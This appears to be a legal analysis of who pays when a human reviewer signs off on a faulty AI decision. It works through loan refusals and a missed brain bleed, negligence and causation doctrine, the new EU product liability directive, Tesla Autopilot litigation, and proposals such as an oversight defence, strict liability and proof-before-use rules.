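A court that cancels a council's unlawful decision does not usually order the council to compensate the applicant. To get compensation, the applicant generally has to show that somebody broke a contract or a statute, acted carelessly, or supplied a defective product. The reviewer, her employer and the software company could each have to pay, and the reviewer's signature on the decision can help one of them while hurting another.

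### What a negligence claim needs

Negligence law works most simply for physical injuries. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. The software wrongly marks a woman's scan as clear, a radiologist signs the report four seconds later, nobody treats the bleed, and it leaves her disabled. To win a negligence claim she has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed her an obligation to take reasonable care, as doctors and hospitals do to their patients.
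- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- **Causation:** proper care would have prevented the harm, and nothing else broke the link between them.
- **Damage:** she suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

The refused borrower's negligence claim may fail because the lender owed him no duty of care. His loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and English and American courts are reluctant to impose a duty of care to prevent such losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a lender had no duty in negligence to take care in handling a borrower's application to change the terms of a loan. A California bank could apparently admit that nobody read such an application and still defeat a negligence claim.

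In the EU he has a better claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which compensates people for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. He must prove the breach and actual damage, such as the higher interest another lender charged him. The court then presumes the bank was at fault unless the bank proves otherwise. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation cannot escape liability just by blaming someone who works under its authority. The bank therefore can't shift liability to Dana just because it told its officers to read every file.

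### What a review is worth

The best-known test for breach comes from an American case about a missing human overseer, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The man whose job was to stay aboard had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court did not believe his excuse. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

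*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year with software that is wrong in 2% of them, and each error costs an applicant €1,000. Without review, the errors cost applicants €2 million a year. The table compares four kinds of review. The third covers only the 10,000 most doubtful applications, which are assumed to contain half of all the errors.

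| Review | Errors caught | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case at €5, catching half the errors | 1,000 | €1,000,000 | €500,000 |
| Every case at €5, catching a fifth | 400 | €400,000 | €500,000 |
| The 10,000 most doubtful cases at €20, catching 70% of their errors | 700 | €700,000 | €200,000 |
| A click on every case at €0.10, catching none | 0 | €0 | €10,000 |

Hand's test requires review if reviewers would catch more than 25% of errors, because each review costs €5 and the expected harm in each decision is €20. If reviewers would catch half the errors, a lender that skips review to save €500,000 is careless, because it lets €1 million of harm happen. If they would catch only a fifth, the test does not require review. A lender that has never tested its reviewers does not know whether their catch rate is above 25%.

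The calculation gets worse for the lender if reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch half the errors but wrongly overturn 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, they add 980 errors. If these also cost €1,000 each, the review prevents a net €20,000 of harm and still costs €500,000.

A low catch rate doesn't necessarily clear the lender, though, because the claimant can point to any other precaution that was worth its cost. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would have been well worth it. It's also no defence that every other lender approves refusals in nine seconds. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for having no working radios, although most of the industry did without them.

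Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula breaks down for some AI. If a hospital buys software because it finds patterns that no clinician can see, the burden on a clinician of verifying its output "approaches infinity". That is a good reason not to blame the clinician, but it doesn't excuse the hospital from taking less burdensome precautions, such as testing the software on old scans with known diagnoses.

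Courts rarely make this calculation. American judges usually tell jurors only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. Still, a bank's lawyers would struggle to explain why it refused to spend €500,000 to spare its applicants €1 million.

### An empty review as the breach

Dana's eight seconds cost the bank about ten cents if her time costs €45 an hour. If a proper €5 review would have caught half the errors, the bank's failure to provide one may be the breach, and her signature makes the breach easier to prove. The bank set up a procedure for checking decisions, so it cannot easily claim that it never thought a check was necessary.

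An empty review can also cause harm by making people drop other precautions. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a lighthouse lamp went out. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had done so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. In the same way, the hospital may have chosen software that misses more bleeds because a radiologist was supposed to read every scan. If she signs without reading the scans, the patient is worse off than if the hospital had admitted that nobody was checking and bought more sensitive software.

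### The reviewer and her employer

Claimants usually sue the employer because it has more money and better insurance. Vicarious liability generally makes an employer pay for its employees' carelessness at work. If the radiologist had plenty of time and never looked at the scan, the hospital pays for her negligence. If the hospital gave her only four seconds per scan, the hospital itself would be careless and she may have a defence, although a doctor is expected to object to such conditions more firmly than a junior loan officer would be. The hospital is likely to pay in either case, which makes her signature less important.

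There are exceptions. In Germany, an employer can avoid this kind of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, unless it owed the claimant a duty under a contract. Training records and test results could help prove this. In the UK, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that Barclays was not vicariously liable for assaults by a self-employed doctor who had examined its job applicants. A bank that outsourced its reviews might try the same argument, but it could still be liable for carelessness in choosing the contractor or setting the workload.

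The reviewer should worry more about a claim from her employer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver ran over his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name to recover the money. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to do this except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, and German courts limit what careless employees owe their employers. But these protections may not cover an employee who signs "I have read the scan" when she hasn't, because that is worse than carelessness.

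### Signatures that carry liability by rule

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every motion filed in a US federal civil case. By signing and filing it, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law, and that its factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence. A lawyer who signs without checking can face a penalty even if the other side spots the error and loses nothing.

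AI has made this duty much easier to breach. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family sued over a hoverboard that they said had caught fire. One of their lawyers asked his firm's AI tool to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. A federal judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two of his colleagues had not used the AI, but the judge fined them $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion and they had not read it.

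Employers can also be made to pay for what their employees sign. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that Rule 11 allowed sanctions only against the lawyer who signed, because the duty was personal. Since the rule changed in 1993, a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. In July 2025 a judge in Colorado ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay $3,000 together over a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, and fined a second lawyer the same amount.

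Rule 11 works reasonably well because a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and can refuse to sign. It would be much less fair to Dana, who can do neither without risking her job. The sums are also small, and a fine usually goes to the court, not to anyone the mistake has harmed.

### Whether a proper review would have helped

A claimant who proves that a review was empty can still lose, because a proper one might have made no difference. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), an English hospital doctor sent away a man who was vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic, and the man died. The doctor had been careless, but the widow lost her claim because her husband would probably have died anyway.

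A low catch rate can therefore defeat a claim. If competent radiologists would notice only 40% of the bleeds that the software misses, a proper review would probably not have helped the woman in our example, and she could lose her whole claim on the usual civil standard. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient merely for a reduced chance of recovery. French courts do compensate lost chances, so in France the woman might recover 40% of her loss.

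The hospital should not be able to defeat the claim by proving that its own radiologists perform poorly. English law compares what happened with what careful treatment would have achieved, and a defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that it would have made a second careless mistake. The relevant catch rate is therefore that of a competent reviewer with enough time.

### Whether the sign-off protects the provider

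The software company can argue that the radiologist made the final decision, so her approval broke the chain of causation between its faulty software and the injury. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) lends support to this argument. In that case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that apparently contained a decomposed snail. Lord Atkin held that manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care when products reach them with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Human review of an AI output looks very much like an intermediate examination.

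However, the chance that someone will examine a product protects its manufacturer only if the manufacturer could reasonably expect the examiner to find the fault. Courts also tend not to treat another person's carelessness as breaking the chain of causation if it was foreseeable. Many experiments have shown reviewers accepting wrong advice, so an AI provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a reviewer doing so.

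Liability can shift to a user who knows of a fault and keeps using the product. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a piece of metal flew off a badly hardened chisel and injured a worker's eye. The chisel had splintered before, and a senior worker knew this but kept it in use. The court held the employer responsible, not the manufacturer. A provider would be in a similar position to the manufacturer if it had warned the hospital that the software missed bleeds on a certain scanner and the hospital kept using it with that scanner.

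American providers of medical software may also be able to rely on a rule that applies to drug companies, which can usually meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. The rule would help providers only against claims about missing warnings, not claims that the software was badly designed.

### The new European product rules

Strict liability makes some of these arguments unnecessary. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and it treats AI providers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

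The directive will not help the refused borrower. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble rules out claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. He could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but he would have to show that the lending software was unsafe, not just that its decision about him was wrong.

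The woman with the missed bleed has a much better case. She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways.

**Disclosure.** Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as an expert's opinion that the bleed was visible on the scan, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the provider to present technical material in a form she and the judge can understand. These rules apply to the defendant, so if she sues only the provider, she will need national law to get the hospital's review logs.

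**Presumption of a defect.** The court presumes that the software was defective if any of these is true:

- the provider fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- she shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging, so a provider that omits those logs could face a presumption that its product is defective. The AI Act's logging and oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so for now a claimant would need to rely on another safety rule.

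If the software was defective and the claimant's injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

**Complex cases.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because nobody can explain how the model reached its answer, the court must presume the defect, the causal link, or both. The claimant must still show that whatever she wants presumed is likely. Htin's article omits this condition when it says courts must presume causation whenever the technology is too complex to explain.

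The provider can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

### A careless reviewer is no discount

Article 13 of the European Union directive is the most important provision for human oversight. Under it, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If defective software and a careless radiologist together cause a patient's injury, the software provider owes the patient full compensation for the harm the directive covers. The provider may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The preamble's example of a third party is a hacker, but the wording of Article 13 does not exclude a human reviewer.

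The provider has a better chance of relying on the radiologist's role earlier, when the court decides whether the software was defective. The court must consider the product's instructions and foreseeable use. The provider can argue that it sold the software as an aid for doctors who read the scan themselves, so nobody was entitled to expect it to find every bleed. The patient can reply that, according to the preamble, warnings do not make an unsafe product safe and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A provider that knows doctors will stop looking carefully should probably design its software to account for that.

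A contract between the provider and the hospital cannot take away the patient's rights, but it can determine who ultimately pays. A clause that makes the hospital responsible for "human verification of all outputs" may protect the provider more than any defence it could raise against the patient's claim.

A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under the directive, so the patient has to sue it under national law. The hospital can be liable as a manufacturer if it develops its own system, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service.

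### Which countries are ready

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial software update after that date can make an old system count as a new product.

EU countries have to turn the directive into national law, and many are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag has since passed its law, on 8 October, but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

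The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a patient in a country that is late in adopting it may have to rely on the old rules and perhaps claim compensation from the state for the delay. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed easier wording for the "excessive difficulties" condition, which may conflict with the directive. The directive does not bind the UK, where a 1987 Act based on the old European rules still applies and does not clearly cover software sold on its own.

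### What the withdrawn directive left behind

The European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. In some cases it would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did.

The directive might not have done much for people harmed by a signed-off decision. Its preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person made the decision, because claimants could trace the harm to a human act as they would without AI. On that reasoning, a reviewer's click could have taken a claim outside the directive, even though the click is often what makes responsibility hard to trace.

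Claims against deployers therefore depend largely on national law. *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* (Caron and Bonneville) describes the position in France. A claimant must generally prove fault, which is harder than proving a defect, but judges can infer fault from serious, precise and consistent evidence, including a breach of the AI Act. Professionals who control an AI system may also be liable for harm it causes under their supervision. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, so our borrower might do better in Paris than in London. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament in October about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

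### Sharing the blame with the machine's maker

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured. Like a reviewer, McGee was supposed to watch an automated system and step in when it failed.

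The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33% of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla. The company had argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, the other victim, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million. Under the new European directive, a manufacturer found liable for the same defect would owe the victims the whole covered loss and could then try to recover some of it from the driver.

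The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber has urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, partly because it thinks the verdict would force carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse it, or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

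If the verdict stands, it will show that a distracted human does not always become a moral crumple zone that absorbs all the blame. But the jury still assigned two-thirds of it to McGee, and its findings do not bind other juries.

In California lawsuits since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. A hospital can therefore blame the provider, and the provider can blame the radiologist who signed, but neither can blame the software alone.

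### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

In many American cases, a jury decides whether a professional was careless. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage.

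Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to our hospital case. They told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and varied what they said about an AI system. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants heard | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
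| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often it misses things | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and how often it raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

With about 130 people in each group, differences of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The AI's agreement alone therefore gave the radiologist no clear protection, but its disagreement made the radiologist's position considerably worse. In the brain bleed case, telling people how often the AI raised false alarms removed that disadvantage. A hospital that knows its software's error rates can therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients.

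Participants in both experiments read short written stories. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other, which could change the results, and most European civil cases have no jury. But doctors can respond to these incentives without being sued. A radiologist who overrides a false alarm gets little credit, because the patient goes home healthy. If she overrides a correct alarm and is sued, the jury will see from the log that the AI was right. Agreeing with the AI may feel safer, even when her own reading of the scan is better.

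## Whether proof of oversight should be a defence

A bank that pays for careful review will want some protection when a mistake still gets through. Present law gives it a little, since an applicant finds it harder to prove that a careful bank was careless. Legislatures and courts could go further, in the bank's favour or the applicant's, and four rules have serious support:

- **Oversight defence:** an organisation that documents its oversight pays less, or nothing.
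- **Missing-record presumption:** if the decision record is missing or inadequate, the court presumes that no oversight took place unless the organisation proves otherwise.
- **Strict liability:** the deployer or provider pays for the harm from a wrong decision, whatever the reviewer did.
- **Proof before use:** an organisation may not use a system until it has shown that its reviewers improve outcomes.

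### The case for a defence

People who know that something went wrong tend to think that somebody should have prevented it. Htin argues in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that this hindsight bias is worse with AI. Often not even the developer can explain the failure, so a court has little besides the outcome to go on, and a company cannot tell in advance how much care is enough. With a defence, the company would know what standard to meet and have a reason to spend money on meeting it.

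Htin proposes three duties:

1. **Deployers** must design the work so that people and software can really collaborate. In lending, the officer's screen should show when an applicant is unlike the people the model learned from, and which facts weighed most. Staff should also practise on cases where the software fails.
2. **Developers** must show that their systems are technically robust. After a harm that nobody can explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
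3. **Both** must keep monitoring the system after launch. Developers would have to fix known faults, and deployers would have to report major failures and near misses to a central database.

The first duty would help Dana most, because a bank could not meet it with a screen that shows only a score. The second is close to a paperwork defence, because Htin would let a developer rebut the presumption with documents showing that it had followed every step of the relevant parts of NIST's risk framework. A company could do that and still sell software that hides the applicant's bank statements from the officer.

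According to Htin, Texas already has a safe harbour that protects developers from liability if they comply with NIST's framework or a similar one. Only the state can enforce that law, so the safe harbour would not help a bank against a claim by an applicant it had refused.

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered a similar idea, a presumption that a company was not at fault if it had complied with safety rules. The group rejected it because the technology changes quickly and providers have to react to new dangers before any rule-maker can. It preferred instead to shift the burden of proof onto a company that breaks a safety rule.

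In a negligence case, a careful bank already wins if the court believes that its review was careful. A special defence would save that bank some trouble, but it would most help a careless bank with good documents.

### When the record is missing

The bank makes and stores the record of a loan decision, and the applicant can do neither. If a missing record hurt only the applicant, the bank might do best by keeping no record. A presumption against the bank when the record is missing removes that incentive.

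Courts have used this rule in medicine. In *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin*, Gregoria Valcin nearly died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy about a year and a half after an operation to sterilise her, according to LexPlug's summary. The hospital could not produce the records of the operation. Without them, her expert could not say whether the hospital had been negligent, according to a later Florida decision, *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer*.

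In *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987), Justice Adkins held for the Florida Supreme Court that a surgeon is presumed to have operated negligently if the hospital's negligence causes essential records to be missing or inadequate and this prevents the patient from making her case. The hospital can then try to prove otherwise. A lower court would have barred the hospital from rebutting the presumption, but Adkins held that this would violate due process.

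Germany has a narrower rule. If a doctor does not record an essential measure, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. According to Altmeyers' *Patient rights act*, the patient must still prove that the treatment was wrong and caused the harm. Under a similar rule, the court would presume that nobody opened our applicant's bank statements, but he would still have to show that opening them would have got him the loan.

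The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a presumption for AI as well. If a company had no logs or refused the victim reasonable access to them, the court would presume that the missing information proved the victim's point. A bank that had to pay because its software kept no logs could recover the money from the provider. The experts would require logging only where it is proportionate. A talking doll, for example, should not record a child's conversations, because the loss of privacy would outweigh the benefit. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive contained a related presumption against defendants who disobeyed a disclosure order, according to cep's *AI Liability*.

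Whether the presumption arises depends on what counts as an inadequate record. If the bank has a complete log of Dana's eight-second review, nothing is missing and the presumption may never arise. The applicant can use that log to show that the review was empty, but a bank could also learn to produce fuller-looking logs of equally empty reviews.

### Paying whatever the reviewer did

Under strict liability, the applicant would not have to find out how the officer handled the application. The bank chose the software, set the workload and earns the interest, so it would treat compensation for wrong refusals as a business cost. Faking a review would not help the bank in court.

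The new EU product rules already make software manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, without proof of carelessness. In September 2024, the European Parliament's research service recommended going further by including strict liability in the AI Liability Directive, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. A later study for the Parliament by Andrea Bertolini, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), found existing EU rules inadequate for complex and opaque AI systems, according to CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*.

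The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted strict liability mainly for machines that move in public, such as self-driving cars and delivery robots. If two companies operate the technology together, the one with more control over the risk would pay. Lending software does not fit this well because, as the group notes, strict liability typically covers physical harm to people or property and excludes purely financial loss.

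Another of their proposals fits the bank's case better. A company that uses software in place of an employee should be liable for the software as it would be for the employee. In their example, a hospital has to pay when a surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, even though the hospital took every possible care. The software is held to the standard of a human until software in general outperforms humans, and then to the standard of comparable products on the market. An officer who counted a repaid debt as unpaid would have been careless, so the bank would be liable for software that did the same. The man would still need a law that lets him claim for a financial loss.

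Htin objects that strict liability would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development, because developers would pay for misuse by others. Htin also thinks a continuing duty of care suits systems that change after launch better than a single test for defects does. The article gives no figures for the effect on innovation, and the open-source objection hardly applies to a bank, which controls how it uses the software.

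### Proof before use

Green wants government agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports this and makes it part of a broader approach. Because democracies do not assume that officials are honest and able, they hold elections, divide powers and allow appeals, which gives citizens better reason to trust officials. Laux gives the example of the jury, which has twelve members partly because one might be corrupt.

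He would treat the people who oversee AI the same way, since they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He sets out six principles, which the table applies to the bank.

| Principle | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Produce evidence that its officers catch errors |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditors from time to time |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide difficult cases |
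| Limited competence of institutions | Make sure that no single body does all the checking, and that others can check it |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let applicants appeal, and answer to them in court |
| Transparency | Publish how its oversight works and how well it performs, in terms the public can follow |

Laux mainly had public bodies in mind, though he thinks the principles can be relevant to companies. He admits that the principles conflict. For instance, new auditors are harder to capture but know less about the system. A group can also amplify its members' errors. He says two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgements, so if the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches was meant to improve accuracy, the Act should have required a third person.

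On this approach, someone other than the bank should test whether its oversight works, and a court should not accept the bank's own paperwork as proof. Laux wants technical standards under the AI Act to require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to assess the person and the machine as one system, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where this has worked.

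Improvement is harder to define. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, and Laux warns that written evidence can create an illusion of certainty about fairness. The bank could plant repaid debts in its files and count how many its officers find, but it could not judge from that count whether its lending policy is fair.

The rule could also backfire if the officers overturn more right answers than wrong ones. The bank could not show that the officers improve outcomes, so it could not use the software, even if applicants would be better off with the software alone. A sensible version of the rule would let the bank drop the officers' review, disclose that the decisions are automated, and accept the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

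### A promise to pay as evidence

Under each of these rules, a court or regulator has to work out what the reviewers did or what harm resulted. A company could instead show that its oversight is real by promising to pay a large sum if the oversight fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models when such promises work in contracts between businesses. It does not cover fines on reviewers or banks.

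Suppose our bank hires an outside firm to check its AI's lending decisions. The bank cannot tell good checkers from bad ones, because both return the same signed files. But a firm with capable staff can afford to promise a large payment for every failure, unlike one that gives its staff eight seconds per file.

The payment has to exceed the loss because the bank cannot always prove that the firm failed. If it can prove 85% of failures, the payment must be at least 1/0.85, or about 1.2, times the loss to compensate it on average. The checkers may also use the same underlying AI model as the software they check, and so miss the same mistakes. If that cuts the chance of proof by 40%, to 51%, the payment must be about twice the loss. But courts limit such payments. English courts refuse to enforce one that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, and American courts compare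 it with the actual or expected loss.

Bauer makes three main assumptions:

1. Firms promise the largest payment that the law might allow. A court enforces it in full if it accepts that keeping capable human backup is a legitimate interest, and otherwise enforces only compensation for the actual loss.
2. A court accepts that interest only if promises of this kind would really distinguish capable firms from the rest, given how much people expect courts to enforce.
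3. Cases differ in how large the payment must be, but it always has to exceed the loss because proof is never certain.

The main result is that expectations about the courts can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to enforce payments only up to the actual loss, the promises no longer distinguish good firms from bad ones. Courts then see no interest to protect, and do limit payments to the actual loss. This outcome is always stable. Where the law allows much larger payments, another outcome is also stable, in which the promises distinguish good firms from bad ones.

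With Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point is an expected payment of 1.77 times the loss. If the expected payment is above that point, it rises towards four times the loss, and if it is below, it falls back to the loss itself. If insurers withdraw cover and firms can no longer afford 1.77 times the loss, the promises can stop working, and restoring the cover later will not normally make them work again. In one run of the model, withdrawing cover for one period did no lasting damage, but three periods were enough to make the collapse permanent.

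Bauer proved the core of this argument in the proof-checking language Lean, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The second assumption is the weakest. Bauer says no decided case supports it, and it would have judges base their rulings on whether a type of promise works across a whole market. The English figure of four times the loss comes from litigation over a default interest rate, which has little to do with AI. Firms can also avoid the problem by writing the payment into the contract as part of the price, since the English limit applies only to penalties for breach. Bauer calculates that the harm from the collapse cannot exceed the cost of redrafting the contract this way.

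The payment would go to the bank, so it would not help our applicant. The idea is still a useful contrast to an oversight defence, which lets a firm pay less when its reviewers fail by producing documents. Here the firm agrees to pay more when they fail, which is a bad bargain if they don't properly check the decisions.

### Three versions of the loan refusal

To compare the four rules, assume that the applicant can claim for a financial loss and that, except under strict liability, he must show the bank was careless.

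- **Careful review, missed error.** Ruth reads the whole file. The man's repayment appears under the name of a debt collector, so she does not recognise it and wrongly refuses the loan.
- **Empty review, right result.** Dana approves the refusal in eight seconds. The man could not have afforded the loan, so the refusal was correct.
- **Careful review, lost record.** Ruth does exactly what she did in the first version, but the bank later loses the log.

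| Rule | Careful review, missed error | Empty review, right result | Careful review, lost record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight defence | The man bears most or all of the loss | No loss to compensate, and good paperwork may also satisfy a regulator | The bank did the work but cannot use the defence |
| Missing-record presumption | The record is complete, so he probably loses | No loss to compensate | The bank pays unless it can prove the review another way |
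| Strict liability | The bank pays although it was careful | The bank pays nothing and has no reason to change Dana's job | The bank pays, with or without the log |
| Proof before use | The bank may have done its duty, but he needs some other rule to be paid | The bank has broken the rule if it never tested eight-second reviews | Same as the first version |

Neither an oversight defence nor strict liability produces an obviously absurd result when Ruth misses the error. The defence leaves the loss with an innocent man, while strict liability shifts it to a bank that did nothing wrong.

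The man has lost nothing that money would replace, so the three rules about compensation fit Dana's case poorly. The next applicant in her queue may be the one with the repaid debt, but only proof before use, or a regulator, would get her more time.

The presumption is hardest to justify in the case of the lost log, because the court would presume something false. The bank could rebut it with Ruth's testimony, a backup or a record of her phone calls. Florida's version also limits the unfairness by applying only if the hospital was negligent in losing the record. A bank under the same rule would not face the presumption if a fire destroyed the log and its backups despite sensible precautions.

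### How banks and reviewers would respond

A defence based on paperwork rewards sign-off without proper review. In the earlier example of Hand's test, clicking to approve decisions cost the bank €10,000 a year, while reviewing them properly cost €500,000. If both earned the same defence, the bank would save €490,000 a year by just clicking.

Supporters can reply that the law should make the defence harder to earn. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring written reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. An independent test of how often reviewers catch the AI's errors would be better still. But a bank with such strong evidence could usually win a negligence case without a special defence. Good oversight seems a better reason to reduce a fine, which punishes the bank's conduct, than to reduce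 compensation, which covers the man's loss.

A bank that is strictly liable for mistakes still has a reason to pay for reviewers, because catching errors reduces the compensation it owes. In the Hand example, officers who catch half the errors would save the bank €1 million a year in compensation, twice what they cost. Critics of strict liability are therefore partly wrong to worry that a bank will stop paying for reviewers if it has to pay for mistakes anyway.

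However, this works only if the victims claim, and most people wrongly refused a loan never find out about the mistake. If one in ten claimed, the officers would save the bank only €100,000, so it would probably dismiss them. Courts would have to award ten times the loss to restore the incentive, by the same reasoning as in Bauer's model, but few would. Telling applicants how the software reached its result would help more, because more of them would discover mistakes and claim compensation.

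Heavy personal liability could make the reviewer's judgement worse. Laux notes that doctors already face liability claims, and suggests considering such claims against overseers who don't yet face them. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override an AI and a tragedy follows, and blamed for enforcing bias if they follow an AI that discriminates.

The reviewer's response depends on which mistake costs her more. Suppose Ruth would have to pay €10,000 for wrongly overriding the AI but €2,000 for wrongly agreeing with it. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong, agreeing has an expected cost of €1,200 and overriding has an expected cost of €4,000, so it is still in her interest to agree. Overriding has the lower expected cost only if she is more than 83% sure that the AI is wrong. If the penalties were swapped, she would override whenever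 she thought the chance of an error was above 17%, and would reject many good recommendations. Equal penalties would remove the bias, but if they were heavy, sensible people might refuse the job.

One reply is that reviewers will not bother to look unless they have a personal stake. That is a good argument for disciplining a reviewer who signs a false statement, but a weak one for holding her liable for honest mistakes. Laux's later paper with Hannah Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), criticises the Act for making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias when deployers control many of its causes. A reviewer usually controls even fewer of those causes.

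### Disagreements about facts and about fairness

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies would respond to a paperwork defence with empty reviews, how often banks lose records innocently, or whether strict liability would make them lend less. Bauer's second assumption is also a claim about facts, and a single court ruling could refute it.

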